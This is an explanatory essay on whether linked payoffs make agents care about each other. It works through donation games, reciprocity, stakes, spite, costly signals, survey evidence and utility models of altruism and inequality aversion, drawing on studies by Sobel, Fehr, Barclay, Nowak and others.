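# Do shared incentives make agents care about one another?

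## What it means to care about another agent's payoff

Agents are interdependent when one's payoff depends on what another does or on how well the other fares. The agents may be people, animals, firms or computer programs. Two business partners who split their profits are interdependent, and so are two runners competing for the same medal. Economists, evolutionary biologists and social psychologists have all studied how interdependence changes behaviour. It gives partners a reason to help each other and rivals a reason to get in each other's way. It is harder to tell whether it also changes what the agents want, so that partners come to value each other's success for its own sake and rivals come to resent it.

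To say whether an agent cares about another's payoff, we need to distinguish what it gets from what it pursues. An agent's *material payoff* is what it receives from an outcome, in money, points, offspring or reward, not counting any concern for others. Its *utility* is the quantity that its choices maximise. The two are the same for a purely selfish agent. They differ when an agent has an *other-regarding preference*, a willingness to give up some of its own material payoff to raise or lower another's without expecting a later return. Goodwill is a positive weight on another agent's payoff in one's own utility, and spite is a negative one.

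Incentives are *aligned* when what benefits one agent also benefits the other, fully or in part. For example, two workers, Ana and Ben, pack boxes for a firm that pays 2 per box. Under team pay, the firm splits the total equally between them. Ana knows a quicker way to fold the cardboard. If she stopped to show Ben, she would pack one box fewer and he would pack four more. The three extra boxes would earn them 6, and Ana's share would be 3, so she has a reason to teach him even if she cannot stand him.

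Suppose the firm instead runs a tournament, paying a single prize of 10 to whoever packs more. The same lesson would now gain Ben five boxes on Ana, so she has a reason not to teach him, and perhaps to hide his tape. Her feelings about Ben could be the same under both schemes.

### The donation game

Much of the theory uses a simpler setting than a packing room, called the donation game. Each of two players decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The table below shows the material payoffs when b = 3 and c = 1, with Ana's first in each cell.

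| | Ben gives | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ana keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben gives, Ana gets 2 by giving too and 3 by keeping her money. If Ben keeps his, she gets −1 by giving and 0 by keeping. Either way, giving leaves her worse off by 1, the cost c, and the same is true for Ben. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both keep their money and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had given. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The value of Ana's gift to Ben, b, doesn't affect her comparison. Even if the gift were worth 300 to him, it would still cost her 1 and bring her nothing.

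Repetition changes this. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and Ben gives until Ana first refuses, then never gives again. Giving every time earns Ana 2 a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Refusing at once earns her 3 and then nothing. So giving earns her more when 2/(1 − δ) exceeds 3, which means δ is above 1/3 (in general, above c/b). Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity.

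Cooperation in a long game is therefore poor evidence about what the same people would do in a short one. John Nash made this point in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had reported that sophisticated players did not always defect in a repeated dilemma, and Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once.

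### Instrumental and intrinsic concern

Ana may give in the long game without caring about Ben at all. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls such behaviour instrumental reciprocity, in which a selfish agent returns kindness because doing so keeps a profitable relationship going or earns a useful reputation. Under intrinsic reciprocity, the agent prefers to repay others for how they treated it. It will give up material payoff to reward someone who treated it kindly or to hurt someone who treated it badly, whether or not it gets anything in return.

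Sobel illustrates the difference with an imaginary executive named Paul, whose boss, Marsha, fires him after more than ten years because business has turned bad. Paul destroys vital documents on his last day and keeps sabotaging the company's computer files until someone catches him six months later. He no longer works there, nobody is paying him for the sabotage, and it takes time and risks prosecution. Paul could still be acting selfishly if he wants a reputation as a man whom no employer should push around. He may also have disliked Marsha all along and held back only because he feared dismissal. Or the firing itself may have turned him against her, as intrinsic reciprocity would predict.

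These explanations lead to different predictions. If Paul is building a reputation, people need to know that he did it, and he should lose interest as he gets older because he has fewer years left to benefit. If he is taking revenge, he gains nothing from publicising his part in it, and his age should matter little. His behaviour should depend instead on whether Marsha had any choice and how decently she had treated him before. Sobel acknowledges that one observation seldom shows which explanation is right, since a determined theorist can fit almost any behaviour to a favourite one.

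In an experiment by James Cox, which Sobel reviews, each person in one group had $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous person in another group, who received three times the amount and could send some back. In another version, the experimenters imposed the same transfers and told the recipients so. Recipients returned more when the sender had chosen to be generous, and the difference was largest after large transfers. They faced the same distribution of money in both versions, so a fixed weight on the sender's payoff cannot explain the difference.

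This complicates the case of partners. Ana's lesson helped Ben, but he knows that she received half the proceeds. If goodwill is a response to perceived kindness, people may feel less of it toward a helper who visibly profits than toward one who gives something up to help.

### The removal test

While Ana and Ben share their pay, a selfish Ana and a kind Ana would both teach him. To tell the two Anas apart, one has to use the removal test, which means ending the link between her pay and Ben's and seeing whether she still makes sacrifices to help him or, after a tournament, to harm him. In the clean form of the test, a person makes one anonymous choice after the link has ended. The choice must involve a real sacrifice, because even a selfish person may do a favour that requires none. A single anonymous meeting rules out repayment and reputation, and Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) note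 that both evolutionary and economic theories predict that a self-interested agent will defect under those conditions. Researchers usually use the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say.

Workplaces rarely meet these conditions. If the firm started paying Ana and Ben only for their own boxes, teaching Ben to fold would cost Ana 2, but he would know she had taught him and might return the favour.

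In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory with a series of partners. For one group, the chance of another round was 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 4, and each player also received 1 unit per round regardless, so steady cooperation paid well. For the other group, the chance of another round was 1/8 and the temptation to defect was larger, so a selfish player could not gain by cooperating. Cooperation was high in the first group and low in the second, and the difference grew as people learned.

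Everyone then made one-shot anonymous decisions, including a dictator game with a stake of 100 units, worth about $3.33. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of the stake, and people from the uncooperative one gave 9.5%. The experimenters had adjusted the starting sums, and the more generous group began with slightly less money, so differences in wealth do not explain the gap.

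The recipients had also played the earlier games, so givers might have been rewarding the sort of people they had just met. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the exercise online with 237 Americans, using recipients who had not played the earlier games. Giving was 27.4% after the cooperative environment and 16.5% after the other.

So some effect of the incentive lasts after the incentive is gone, at least from one part of an experimental session to the next. The main experiment compared two environments and had no neutral one, which leaves open whether cooperation raised giving or defection lowered it. The recipients were also strangers, so the result concerns generosity in general. A player might have become more generous to everyone without caring in particular about the partners he had cooperated with.

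Habit is the obvious rival explanation. After making their decisions, participants answered three arithmetic problems whose tempting answers are wrong. Among the 65 people who missed at least one, the earlier environment clearly affected giving. Among the 31 who got all of them right, it had no statistically significant effect, though a group that small could fail to reveal a smaller effect. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the environment had reshaped people's intuitive responses, and they count this as a change of preference, in the sense that people had absorbed a new idea of proper behaviour. A sceptic could answer that those who missed a problem were just continuing to act as they had in the previous game.

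A learned rule raises much the same difficulty. People cannot work out every situation afresh, and Sobel suggests that they may sort situations into a few types and apply a rule that usually works to each. "Help the people you work with" is such a rule, and people could easily keep following it after the pay scheme changes. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips in a foreign restaurant she will never visit again. The waiter is not related to her and cannot repay her, and nobody she knows is watching. She may care about the waiter, or she may just be following the rule that people tip in restaurants.

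Varying the benefit of a gift can help to distinguish an agent that values others' payoffs from one that follows a flat rule to give. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, includes a three-player donation game in which the cost of giving can stay fixed while the total benefit to the other two players ranges from 1.1 to 2.4 times that cost. An agent that values the others' payoffs should give more readily as the benefit grows, while one that follows a flat rule should not respond. The method works best in a single meeting, because in a repeated game a larger benefit also makes the others' future cooperation more valuable, and a selfish player would respond to that.

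Even then, it is hard to rule out completely that participants give because they expect something in return. They may not believe an experimenter's promise that nobody will learn who gave what. They may also want to please the experimenters, or at least look good to them. Sobel points out that a selfish person might behave better in the laboratory than elsewhere if impressing the experimenters and other participants were the best way to gain later.

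A dictator game can also miss real concern for others. A generous person may keep the money during the experiment and later give it to someone who needs it more.

### Helping, preferring and cooperating

Discussions of shared incentives tend to treat three claims as one: that linked payoffs produce helpful behaviour, that they produce a lasting preference, and that they are enough for cooperation. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

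Helpful behaviour requires the least of an agent, as Ana's sums under team pay show. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives a starker example. In its simulations, a strategy is only a list of probabilities of cooperating, given what happened in the last round or two, and individuals tend to copy strategies that have earned more. Nothing in the model represents concern for a partner. In populations of 1,000, with one individual in a hundred trying a random new strategy at each update, the donation game still reached its maximum payoff, which requires full cooperation. In populations of 100 with a much lower rate of new strategies, many donation games stayed at low payoffs. The incentives were the same in both cases, so they cannot alone have determined whether cooperation took hold.

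A lasting preference can exist even where no incentive supports it. Sobel mentions employees who do not shirk as retirement approaches and families that stand by dying relatives. These people can be described as selfish players in a long game, but only awkwardly. Still, such cases do not show that the earlier shared incentives created the preference. The employee may have been conscientious when he was hired, and the family had ties of blood and upbringing as well as any material interests its members shared.

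Cooperation can fail even when both parties want the same thing. In another of Sobel's examples, a plumber and a homeowner each gain 10 if the plumber comes during the half of the day when the homeowner has arranged to be at home. If she comes during the other half, both get nothing. He can stay in all day, which guarantees the meeting but leaves him with only 7. Goodwill wouldn't help him work out which half of the day to choose.

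## Helping and harming for one's own sake

Under team pay, Ana taught Ben to fold because she received part of what he earned. To see how much she must receive before helping pays, suppose they leave the packing firm and open neighboring shops, his a café and hers a bookshop. Some of Ben's customers also buy books from Ana, so she earns s for every extra unit he earns. This number is her *stake* in Ben. It is 0 if his trade does nothing for hers and 1 if she gains as much as he does.

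Now suppose Ana can give up c to do Ben a favour worth b to him. She gets back s times b, so she comes out ahead when sb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, her stake s has to exceed 1/3. The table below shows the donation game when each has a stake of 1/2 in what the other gets from it.

| | Ben gives | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Ana keeps** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben each now do better by giving, whether or not the other gives. This removes the dilemma, although neither cares about the other. The dilemma would return at a stake of 0.2. Ana would still be pleased to see the café fill up, but she would lose 1 by giving and get back only 0.6.

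Hamilton's rule, a similar inequality in biology, holds that natural selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is genetic relatedness. Gilbert Roberts generalised the rule in 2005 by replacing relatedness with stake (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021, *Cooperating to show that you care*). Athena Aktipis and colleagues (2018) defined *fitness interdependence* as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. Its sources include shared genes, a long-term mate, a hunting partnership and a group large enough to deter predators.

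One person's stake in another can change quickly, unlike relatedness, which is fixed for life. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, give the example of two footballers who play for the same club but different countries. A stake also grows when the other person would be hard to replace, and it shrinks when one of them is about to leave. If Ana's lease ends next month, for example, she has little reason to help Ben find a new cook.

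If Ben's café brings Ana customers, she profits from keeping him in business even if he never learns who helped him. Anonymity therefore isn't enough for the removal test. It rules out repayment and reputation as motives, but a secret gift to Ben could still be entirely selfish as long as his customers keep buying her books.

### Paying to harm a rival

If Ben had opened a second bookshop, he would have taken some of Ana's sales, and her stake in him, s, would be negative. To decide whether an act is worthwhile, she adds its direct effect on herself to s times its effect on Ben. Stewart and colleagues use this sum to sort acts into four types, which the table below illustrates with effects of 1 on Ana and 3 on Ben.

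| What Ana does | Name of the type | Worth doing when |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 to give Ben 3 | altruism | s > 1/3 |
| Gains 1 and gives Ben 3 | mutualism | s > −1/3 |
| Gains 1 and costs Ben 3 | selfishness | s < 1/3 |
| Pays 1 to cost Ben 3 | spite | s < −1/3 |

These names describe an act's effects, not its motive. In the table, "spite" means harm that benefits the agent who does it, whereas a spiteful agent in the usual sense would do harm even at a loss to itself. A mildly negative stake isn't enough to make harm beneficial. With such a stake in Ben, for example, Ana would still gain by joining him in a street fair that brought both of them readers.

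The packing tournament, with its single prize of 10, gives Ana a much stronger reason to harm Ben. Suppose they are level, and each box he falls behind raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Hiding his tape would take effort worth 1 to her and put him four boxes behind. Her chance of winning would rise from 50% to 70%, which adds 2 to her expected winnings, so she would gain 1 overall. Ben's expected winnings would fall by 2. Her stake in his expected winnings is therefore −1, the lowest possible when two people divide a fixed prize.

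Ben has the same reason to hide her tape. If they both do it, their chances go back to even and each expects 4 instead of 5.

The motive to harm a rival weakens once the result is certain. If Ana is so far ahead that Ben cannot catch her, she gains nothing by hiding his tape. The motive also weakens as more people compete. In a tournament of n people, if Ben's lost chances pass equally to everyone else, Ana gets only 1/(n − 1) of them. With eleven contestants, her stake in his winnings is −1/10. If she gave up 1 to reduce his winnings by 3, she would get back only 0.3, and the other nine contestants would share the remaining 2.7.

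Some people destroy without any such return. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments in which pastoralists could destroy a partner's earnings but gained nothing by doing so. Those who lived with persistent scarcity did so twice as often as those from higher-yield areas. The difference may be a lasting effect of competition. They may also have expected to compete with the same people for pasture later, or the two areas may have differed in some other way.

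The word "stake" can be defined too broadly for such cases. Stewart and colleagues count subjective well-being, along with wealth, among the things a person can gain or lose. On that definition, someone who simply enjoys a rival's failure has a negative stake in the rival, and no observation could distinguish a stake from spite. The removal test works only if a stake consists of material payoff alone.

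### Gifts that cost more than they are worth

Barclay and colleagues describe how a selfish agent might give up 1.6 to give someone else 1, in order to prove that it can be trusted. This seems to exceed the limit that the stake rule sets on selfish help, because no stake of 1 or less could make up for the loss.

In the model, one agent may first help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper with something. The helper repays the trust or betrays it. Neither can observe how large a stake the other has in its welfare. For example, a mother wants to gather firewood and needs a neighbour to watch her child. If she stays at home, both get 0. If she goes and the neighbour watches the child, both gain 1. If the neighbour sleeps instead, the neighbour gains 1.5 and the mother loses 1. A neighbour with a stake of s in the mother's welfare gets 1 + s from watching and 1.5 − s from sleeping,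 and so will watch if s is above 1/4.

The mother cannot see s, the neighbour's stake in her. But suppose the neighbour can first bring her food, losing 1.6 to give her a gain of 1. A neighbour who plans to sleep would gain only 1.5 from her trust. The stake would add nothing, because the mother would gain 1 from the food and lose 1 from the betrayal. Since 1.5 is less than 1.6, that neighbour keeps the food. A neighbour who plans to watch the child would gain 1, plus s times the mother's total gain of 2. That neighbour brings the food if 1 + 2s exceeds 1.6, which requires s to be above 0.3. Only a neighbour who plans to watch the child would bring the food, so the mother can safely trust anyone who does.

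In the general model, agents sometimes make gifts that leave them worse off and are no use to the recipient. Even a slightly hostile agent may help, to show that it isn't hostile enough to betray. Both can happen between agents who will never deal with each other again, but the recipient has to know who helped. If help is secret, agents should stop giving it as a signal but continue to give the help that follows from the stake rule.

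Barclay and colleagues apply the model to the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Women who hunt well give away a larger share of their catch than women who hunt poorly, and they don't get more meat in return. The women say they gain friendships and *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust that come from living in a close group. They may be signalling how much they depend on one another, but they may also just like one another, and the paper has no experiment that could distinguish these explanations.

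Barclay and colleagues argue that if Ana's living depends on Ben, she will feel warmer toward him and more concerned for his welfare. Psychologists describe such concern with a *welfare trade-off ratio*, the value a person places on another's welfare relative to their own. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) treats this ratio as the psychological mechanism that interdependence drives. A person helps when the ratio times b exceeds c, which is the stake rule with a feeling in place of a material return. If Ana's ratio equals her stake in Ben, we can't tell from her choices which of the two she is acting on.

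### Surveys of shared fate

Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the feeling directly in *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They surveyed 1,006 people, most of them in Europe and North America, at 14 points between March and August 2020. Participants rated how far they and their neighbourhood "rise and fall together" and how good they felt when their neighbourhood succeeded. They also rated how willing they would be to take in a neighbour for a week if the neighbour's home became unlivable, and how much they agreed that helping a neighbour in need was the right thing to do. They answered matching questions about humanity and about people from other countries.

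People who reported more shared fate also reported more willingness to help. When the researchers averaged each person's answers over the whole period, the correlations between shared fate and helping ranged from 0.19 to 0.49. When they followed the same person over time, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, and even the largest accounts for only about 3% of the variation. So there is fair evidence that people who feel more interdependent are also more willing to help, but much weaker evidence that a person becomes more willing to help when they feel more interdependent.

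Over the six months, people on average came to feel slightly more strongly that they and their neighbours rise and fall together, but became slightly less willing to take a neighbour in. Willingness fell among those who perceived little shared fate and stayed about the same among those who perceived a lot. The risk of catching an infection from a guest may explain part of the decline. Participants also felt more shared fate with humanity than with their neighbours, but were more willing to help their neighbours.

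Correlations like these cannot show that shared fate caused the willingness to help. Generous people may notice their ties to others more, or some people may agree with any friendly statement. One question asked about feeling good when the neighbourhood succeeds, which is already close to goodwill. Its correlation with thinking it right to help neighbours was 0.49, compared with 0.29 for the question about rising and falling together. The researchers had chosen both questions from a longer scale because they correlated best with helping questions in the first wave, which probably inflated the results. They had not preregistered the study, and participants did not actually have to house anyone.

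Lee, Hare and Blossey (2024), in *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans*, adapted questions about shared fate to other species. They asked 651 American adults about one plant or animal each, from a list of 15 that included deer, oaks and yellowjackets. They kept five of their nine questions, and the answers to these were fairly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.79).

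But people may answer consistently and still be wrong about how much their survival depends on deer. One of the statements that Lee and colleagues dropped was that whatever benefits or harms deer also benefits or harms the respondent. This statement fitted poorly with the others, though it is nearly the definition of a stake. They also built a scale of moral concern for other species, but left it to later research to test whether perceived interdependence predicts that concern.

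### Meeting again

Ana and Ben can have a stake in each other without sharing any customers. If they expect to meet again, each has a reason to keep the other willing to help. If Ben never forgives a refusal, Ana does better by always giving when δ, the chance of another round, is above c/b. The threshold is the same if he plays tit-for-tat, giving first and then copying her previous move. A single refusal then saves her c now but loses her a gift of b in the next round, if there is one.

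This is the stake rule with the chance of another meeting in place of the stake. Ben's harshest penalty in this game is never to forgive, so when that chance is below c/b, he cannot make it in her interest to keep giving.

If the chance of meeting again is 1/3, right at the threshold, a pair meets only 1.5 times on average, so self-interest can support cooperation even between people who will probably never see each other again. If the gift were worth only 1.2, the chance would have to be 5/6, and the pair would meet six times on average.

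Shared customers would make cooperation easier still. If Ana also gains s for every unit Ben gains, refusing saves her only c − sb today. His refusal in the next round then costs her b − sc, because he saves c and she has a stake in that too. She keeps giving when

δ ≥ (c − sb)/(b − sc).

A stake of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/7, and a stake of −0.2 raises it to 1/2. At a stake of −1, as in the tournament, the threshold is 1, so anything less than certainty of another round is too low.

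Even above the threshold, cooperation may never start. Stewart and colleagues point out that if two tit-for-tat players each wrongly expect the other to refuse in the first round, they can keep refusing for many rounds.

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak, 2018) distinguishes two ways of succeeding in repeated games. A partner aims for steady cooperation and responds to refusals in a way that prevents anyone from earning more by exploiting it. A rival makes sure it never earns less than the other player.

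In a long donation game, Ana could act as a partner by returning every gift and overlooking some of Ben's refusals. If she overlooks a fraction g of them, Ben saves 1 each time he refuses but loses 3(1 − g) on average in the next round. Refusing leaves him worse off as long as she overlooks fewer than two in three refusals.

To act as a rival, Ana could return each of Ben's gifts with probability 5/7 and never give otherwise. Ben gives up 1 with each gift and gets back 15/7 on average, so he gains 8/7 and does best to give every time. Ana receives 3 and gives up 5/7 on average, so she gains 16/7, twice as much as he does. Game theorists call this extortion. If Ben adopted the same strategy, each would return only some of the other's gifts, and the giving would die out.

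Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak conclude that large populations and stable relationships favour partners, while small populations and short encounters favour rivals. Neither strategy requires any feeling about the other player. Ana can be a partner to someone she dislikes, and she would have reason to be a rival to a friend in a tournament.

### Firms that depend on each other

Business writers call it *coopetition* when firms cooperate and compete at the same time. Samsung, for instance, supplies parts for Apple's iPhone while selling its own phones. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2025) model such a firm as maximising its own payoff plus D times its partner's payoff, where D runs from 0 to 1.

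D measures how much the firm needs its partner. In the paper's example, an app developer has two goals. Access to a platform has a weight of 0.6, and the developer's dependence for this is 1 because only the platform can provide it. Being found by users has a weight of 0.4, and the dependence is 0.6 because the developer can also advertise elsewhere. The developer's D is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The platform has many other developers to choose from, and its D is only 0.1.

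Pant and Yu say that this concern for the partner is rational self-interest, different in kind from the social preferences that behavioural economists study. The formula alone cannot show this, because a developer whose owner gave the platform's payoff a weight of 0.84 out of goodwill would make exactly the same choices. The two developers' choices would differ only if the dependence changed. If a second, equally good source of access appeared, the developer's reliance on the platform for access would fall from 1 to 1/2, and D would fall from 0.84 to 0.54. A self-interested developer should then do less for the platform, while one acting out of goodwill should carry on as before.

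That is a real difference, but D is a doubtful measure of a stake. A firm can depend on its partner without gaining every time the partner gains. If the platform raised its fees, it would earn more and the developer would earn less. Yet under the formula, 84 cents of every extra dollar the platform took would count as a gain to the developer. Unless some of the partner's gains actually reach the firm, the added term is an other-regarding preference.

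The simulations also have a problem. Pant and Yu report that raising D from 0 to 0.9 increases investment by 57% under one assumption about returns and by 52% under another. But they set the gains from working together to zero in these runs. Under their payoff formula, one firm's investment then has no effect on the other's payoff, so changing D should not affect investment. Either the simulations used a different formula or the figures are wrong. When there are gains from working together, the formula does imply that a higher D increases investment, because each firm counts part of what its partner gains.

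### When the link ends

In the removal test, a self-interested agent stops helping or harming once the stake is gone. If Ben's customers stop buying books and Ana doesn't expect to deal with him again, her stake falls to 0 and she stops paying to help him. When the tournament is over, she leaves his tape alone. If she can see the end coming, her help should tail off beforehand. Self-interest doesn't easily explain Sobel's employees who keep working hard as retirement approaches.

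Ana may go on helping people after her stake in them has gone, or go on fighting them after a rivalry is over, because she has misjudged her stake. People can seldom observe a stake directly, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that they often guess it from the group someone belongs to. Suppose Ana's stake is 0.5 in some of the shopkeepers on her street and −0.5 in the rest. If it is positive for nine in ten, her average stake is 0.4, and she gains by spending 1 to give a randomly chosen shopkeeper 3. If she wrongly believes it is positive for only one in ten, she puts the average at −0.4 and will spend to harm them instead.

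Better information should correct a mistake like this. It may have little effect on a general rule such as "help your neighbours", which Ana might follow without working out what each favour brings her. But if she knows that the link has ended, chooses once in secret and still pays 1 to give Ben 3, she must be either following a rule or showing goodwill, since she no longer has a stake in him.

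## Utility functions that include another's payoff

If Ana keeps paying to help Ben after their shops have stopped sharing customers, she is no longer maximising her material payoff. Economists describe someone like her with a utility function that includes his payoff as well as her own. Most people seem to fit this description. Fehr and Charness (2025) review the evidence in *Social Preferences* and conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. There are several such functions, and they give different predictions about when Ana gives and to whom.

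### A fixed weight

In the simplest version, Ana maximises

U = her payoff + α × Ben's payoff,

where α is her regard weight. The idea is an old one, which Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, trace to the 1880s.

In the donation game, Ana gives whenever α is above c/b, or 1/3, whatever Ben does. This is the stake rule with α in place of s. If both of them have a weight of 1/2, their utilities match the payoffs in the earlier table for a stake of 1/2, but Ana's bank balance doesn't. If she gives and Ben keeps his money, she ends up 0.5 richer with a stake of 1/2 but 1 poorer with a regard weight of 1/2, though she still prefers to give.

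Powers and colleagues derive a threshold for prisoner's dilemmas in general. A player stops wanting to defect on a cooperator when α exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the cooperator's loss. In the donation game, the threshold is again 1/3, whether the other player cooperates or defects, but in other dilemmas the two thresholds can differ. Many textbooks use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects on the other. With these payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so α must exceed 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so α need only exceed 1/4. A player with an α of 1/2 would therefore cooperate only with defectors.

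Stake and regard can also work together. Suppose Ana has a stake of 0.2 in Ben and a regard weight of 0.2, while he has no stake in her. Giving Ben 3 costs her 1 and brings her 0.6 in sales and 0.6 in satisfaction, so she gives. If the stake disappears, she stops giving, though she cares about Ben as much as before. The removal test can therefore miss modest goodwill. To detect it, an experimenter would have to make helping cheaper. With a regard weight of 0.2 and no stake, Ana would still pay 1 to give Ben 6.

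If the weight she puts on his payoff is below −1/3, she would give up 1 unit of her own payoff to reduce his by 3, and she would keep doing so after any rivalry between them had ended.

### Kindness that depends on the other person

If Ana puts a fixed weight on Ben's payoff, the weight is the same whether he is kind or a cheat. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes an alternative that David Levine proposed in 1998, in which a person's altruism depends on how altruistic the others are. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) calls this type-based reciprocity, because Ana responds to what sort of person Ben is.

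Each person in Levine's model has a basic level of kindness k, which can be negative. Ana's weight on Ben's payoff is

α = (k of Ana + λ × k of Ben) / (1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much his kindness matters to her. Suppose Ana's k is 0.4 and λ is 0.5. If Ben's k is also 0.4, her weight on his payoff is 0.4 and she gives in the donation game. If Ben is selfish, with a k of 0, her weight falls to 0.27 and she keeps her money. She hasn't become a less kind person, but she has met someone who brings out less of it.

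Ana cannot see Ben's k and has to infer it from what he does. If he teaches her something under team pay, that is weak evidence about his k, because he would profit from teaching her whatever his k is. If she understands his incentives, working with him should barely change her regard for him. Her regard would rise if she mistook self-interested help for kindness, and she could keep believing he had been kind after team pay ended.

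Levine's approach also helps explain a result that a fixed weight cannot. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in 2003 that responders were more likely to accept 2 out of 10 when the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing than when it had been an even split. In both cases, the responder chose between the same sums of money. Capraro and Perc count this against every model in which utility depends only on monetary payoffs, and they include Levine's. Their criticism seems too strong in Levine's case, because a proposer who passes over an even split gives evidence of being selfish, and in his model such evidence lowers the responder's regard for the proposer.

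### Minding who has more

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality, whichever side of it they are on. With two players, Ana's utility is

- her payoff − β × (her lead over Ben), if she has more;
- her payoff − γ × (his lead over her), if he has more.

Suppose Ben gives in the donation game. If Ana also gives, they have 2 each and her utility is 2. If she keeps her money, she has 3, Ben has −1, and her utility is 3 − 4β. Giving is her best reply if β is at least 1/4, or c/(b + c) in general. This is equivalent to the old threshold. When Ana is ahead, an extra unit for herself adds only 1 − β to her utility, because it also widens a lead she dislikes, while an extra unit for Ben adds β. At β = 1/4, she therefore values a unit for Ben at 1/3 of a unit for herself.

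But if Ben keeps his money, giving costs Ana 1 and puts her 4 behind. Her utility is −1 − 4γ, compared with 0 if she keeps hers too. So mutual refusal remains an equilibrium however strongly they both dislike inequality, and Ana gives only if she is confident that Ben will.

How confident Ana has to be that Ben will give depends on β and γ. Nunnari and Pozzi collected 297 estimates from 41 articles in 2022, and Fehr and Charness report the averages. In dictator games, β averages 0.387 and γ 0.266. With these values, Ana should give only if she thinks Ben is at least 79% likely to give. Across all the experiments, the averages are 0.326 and 0.533, which raise the threshold to 91%. In strategic games, where each player's payoff depends on what the other does, β averages only 0.214. That is below 1/4, so Ana would keep her money even if she were certain that Ben would give. These are averages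 over groups of participants, and few individuals may resemble them.

A player who is behind may also give up some of her own payoff to harm the one who is ahead. If Ana gives up 1 to reduce Ben's payoff by 3, she narrows his lead by 2, which is worth it to her if γ is above 1/2. The average γ is below 1/2 in dictator games and above it in strategic games.

This makes it hard to tell whether a competition has caused resentment. Suppose Ana loses the packing tournament, Ben wins the prize of 10, and she then gets an anonymous chance to pay 1 to reduce his winnings by 3. If she pays, she may resent him because they competed. Or she may dislike having less than he does, in which case she would have done the same if he had won the 10 in a raffle. To tell which, an experimenter has to equalize their earnings first or run the raffle as a comparison.

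Under team pay, by contrast, Ana and Ben earn the same amount. Ana therefore behaves the same whether she dislikes inequality or is selfish, unless she also counts differences in effort as inequality.

Partners may not regard equal shares as fair. In a 1973 experiment by Mikula with Austrian army recruits, two people produced a joint payoff and one of them divided it. When one had contributed 62.5% of the output and the other 37.5%, the better performers asked for 54.5% on average, and the worse performers took 42.7%. Both figures fall between an equal split and a split in proportion to output. Fehr and Charness warn that researchers often deceived participants in early experiments of this type, and that some participants had no real partner.

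Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a model in 2002 in which Ana's utility is a weighted average of her own payoff and a measure of everyone's welfare. That measure is itself a weighted average of the smallest payoff and the total. Suppose all these weights are 1/2. If Ben gives, Ana's utility is 2.5 if she gives and 1.75 if she keeps. If Ben keeps, her utility is −0.25 if she gives and 0 if she keeps. She therefore gives only to someone who gives, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, but she never gives up any of her own payoff to harm someone.

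In one of Charness and Rabin's experiments, half the students chose 375 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 for each. They gave up 25 so that the other person could have 350 more. This is good evidence that some people value another's payoff even when they have less than that person. But a weight just above 1/14 on the other's payoff would be enough to produce that choice, and someone with that weight would keep the money in the donation game.

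Selfish choices are also weak evidence that an agent doesn't care about others' payoffs, because in some situations an agent who does care can't act on it. Fehr and Charness give the example of two responders who face the same offer of 3% of the money. If either accepts, the proposer keeps 97%, and if both accept, a random draw decides who gets the 3%. Each would reject such an offer if alone. But a responder who expects the other to accept can't prevent the unequal outcome and may as well try for the 3%.

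### Caring about another's happiness

Ana might care about how happy Ben is, whatever he earns. His happiness may in turn depend on hers. Let π₁ and π₂ be Ana's and Ben's material payoffs, U₁ and U₂ their utilities, and a and d the weights they put on each other's utility:

U₁ = π₁ + aU₂

U₂ = π₂ + dU₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = π₁ + aπ₂ + adU₁, and therefore

U₁ = (π₁ + aπ₂)/(1 − ad).

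In the same way, U₂ = (π₂ + dπ₁)/(1 − ad). As long as ad is below 1, dividing by 1 − ad changes the size of Ana's utility but not her choices, so she still gives in the donation game if a is above c/b. Ben's feelings for her, d, may make her happier, but they don't affect whether she gives.

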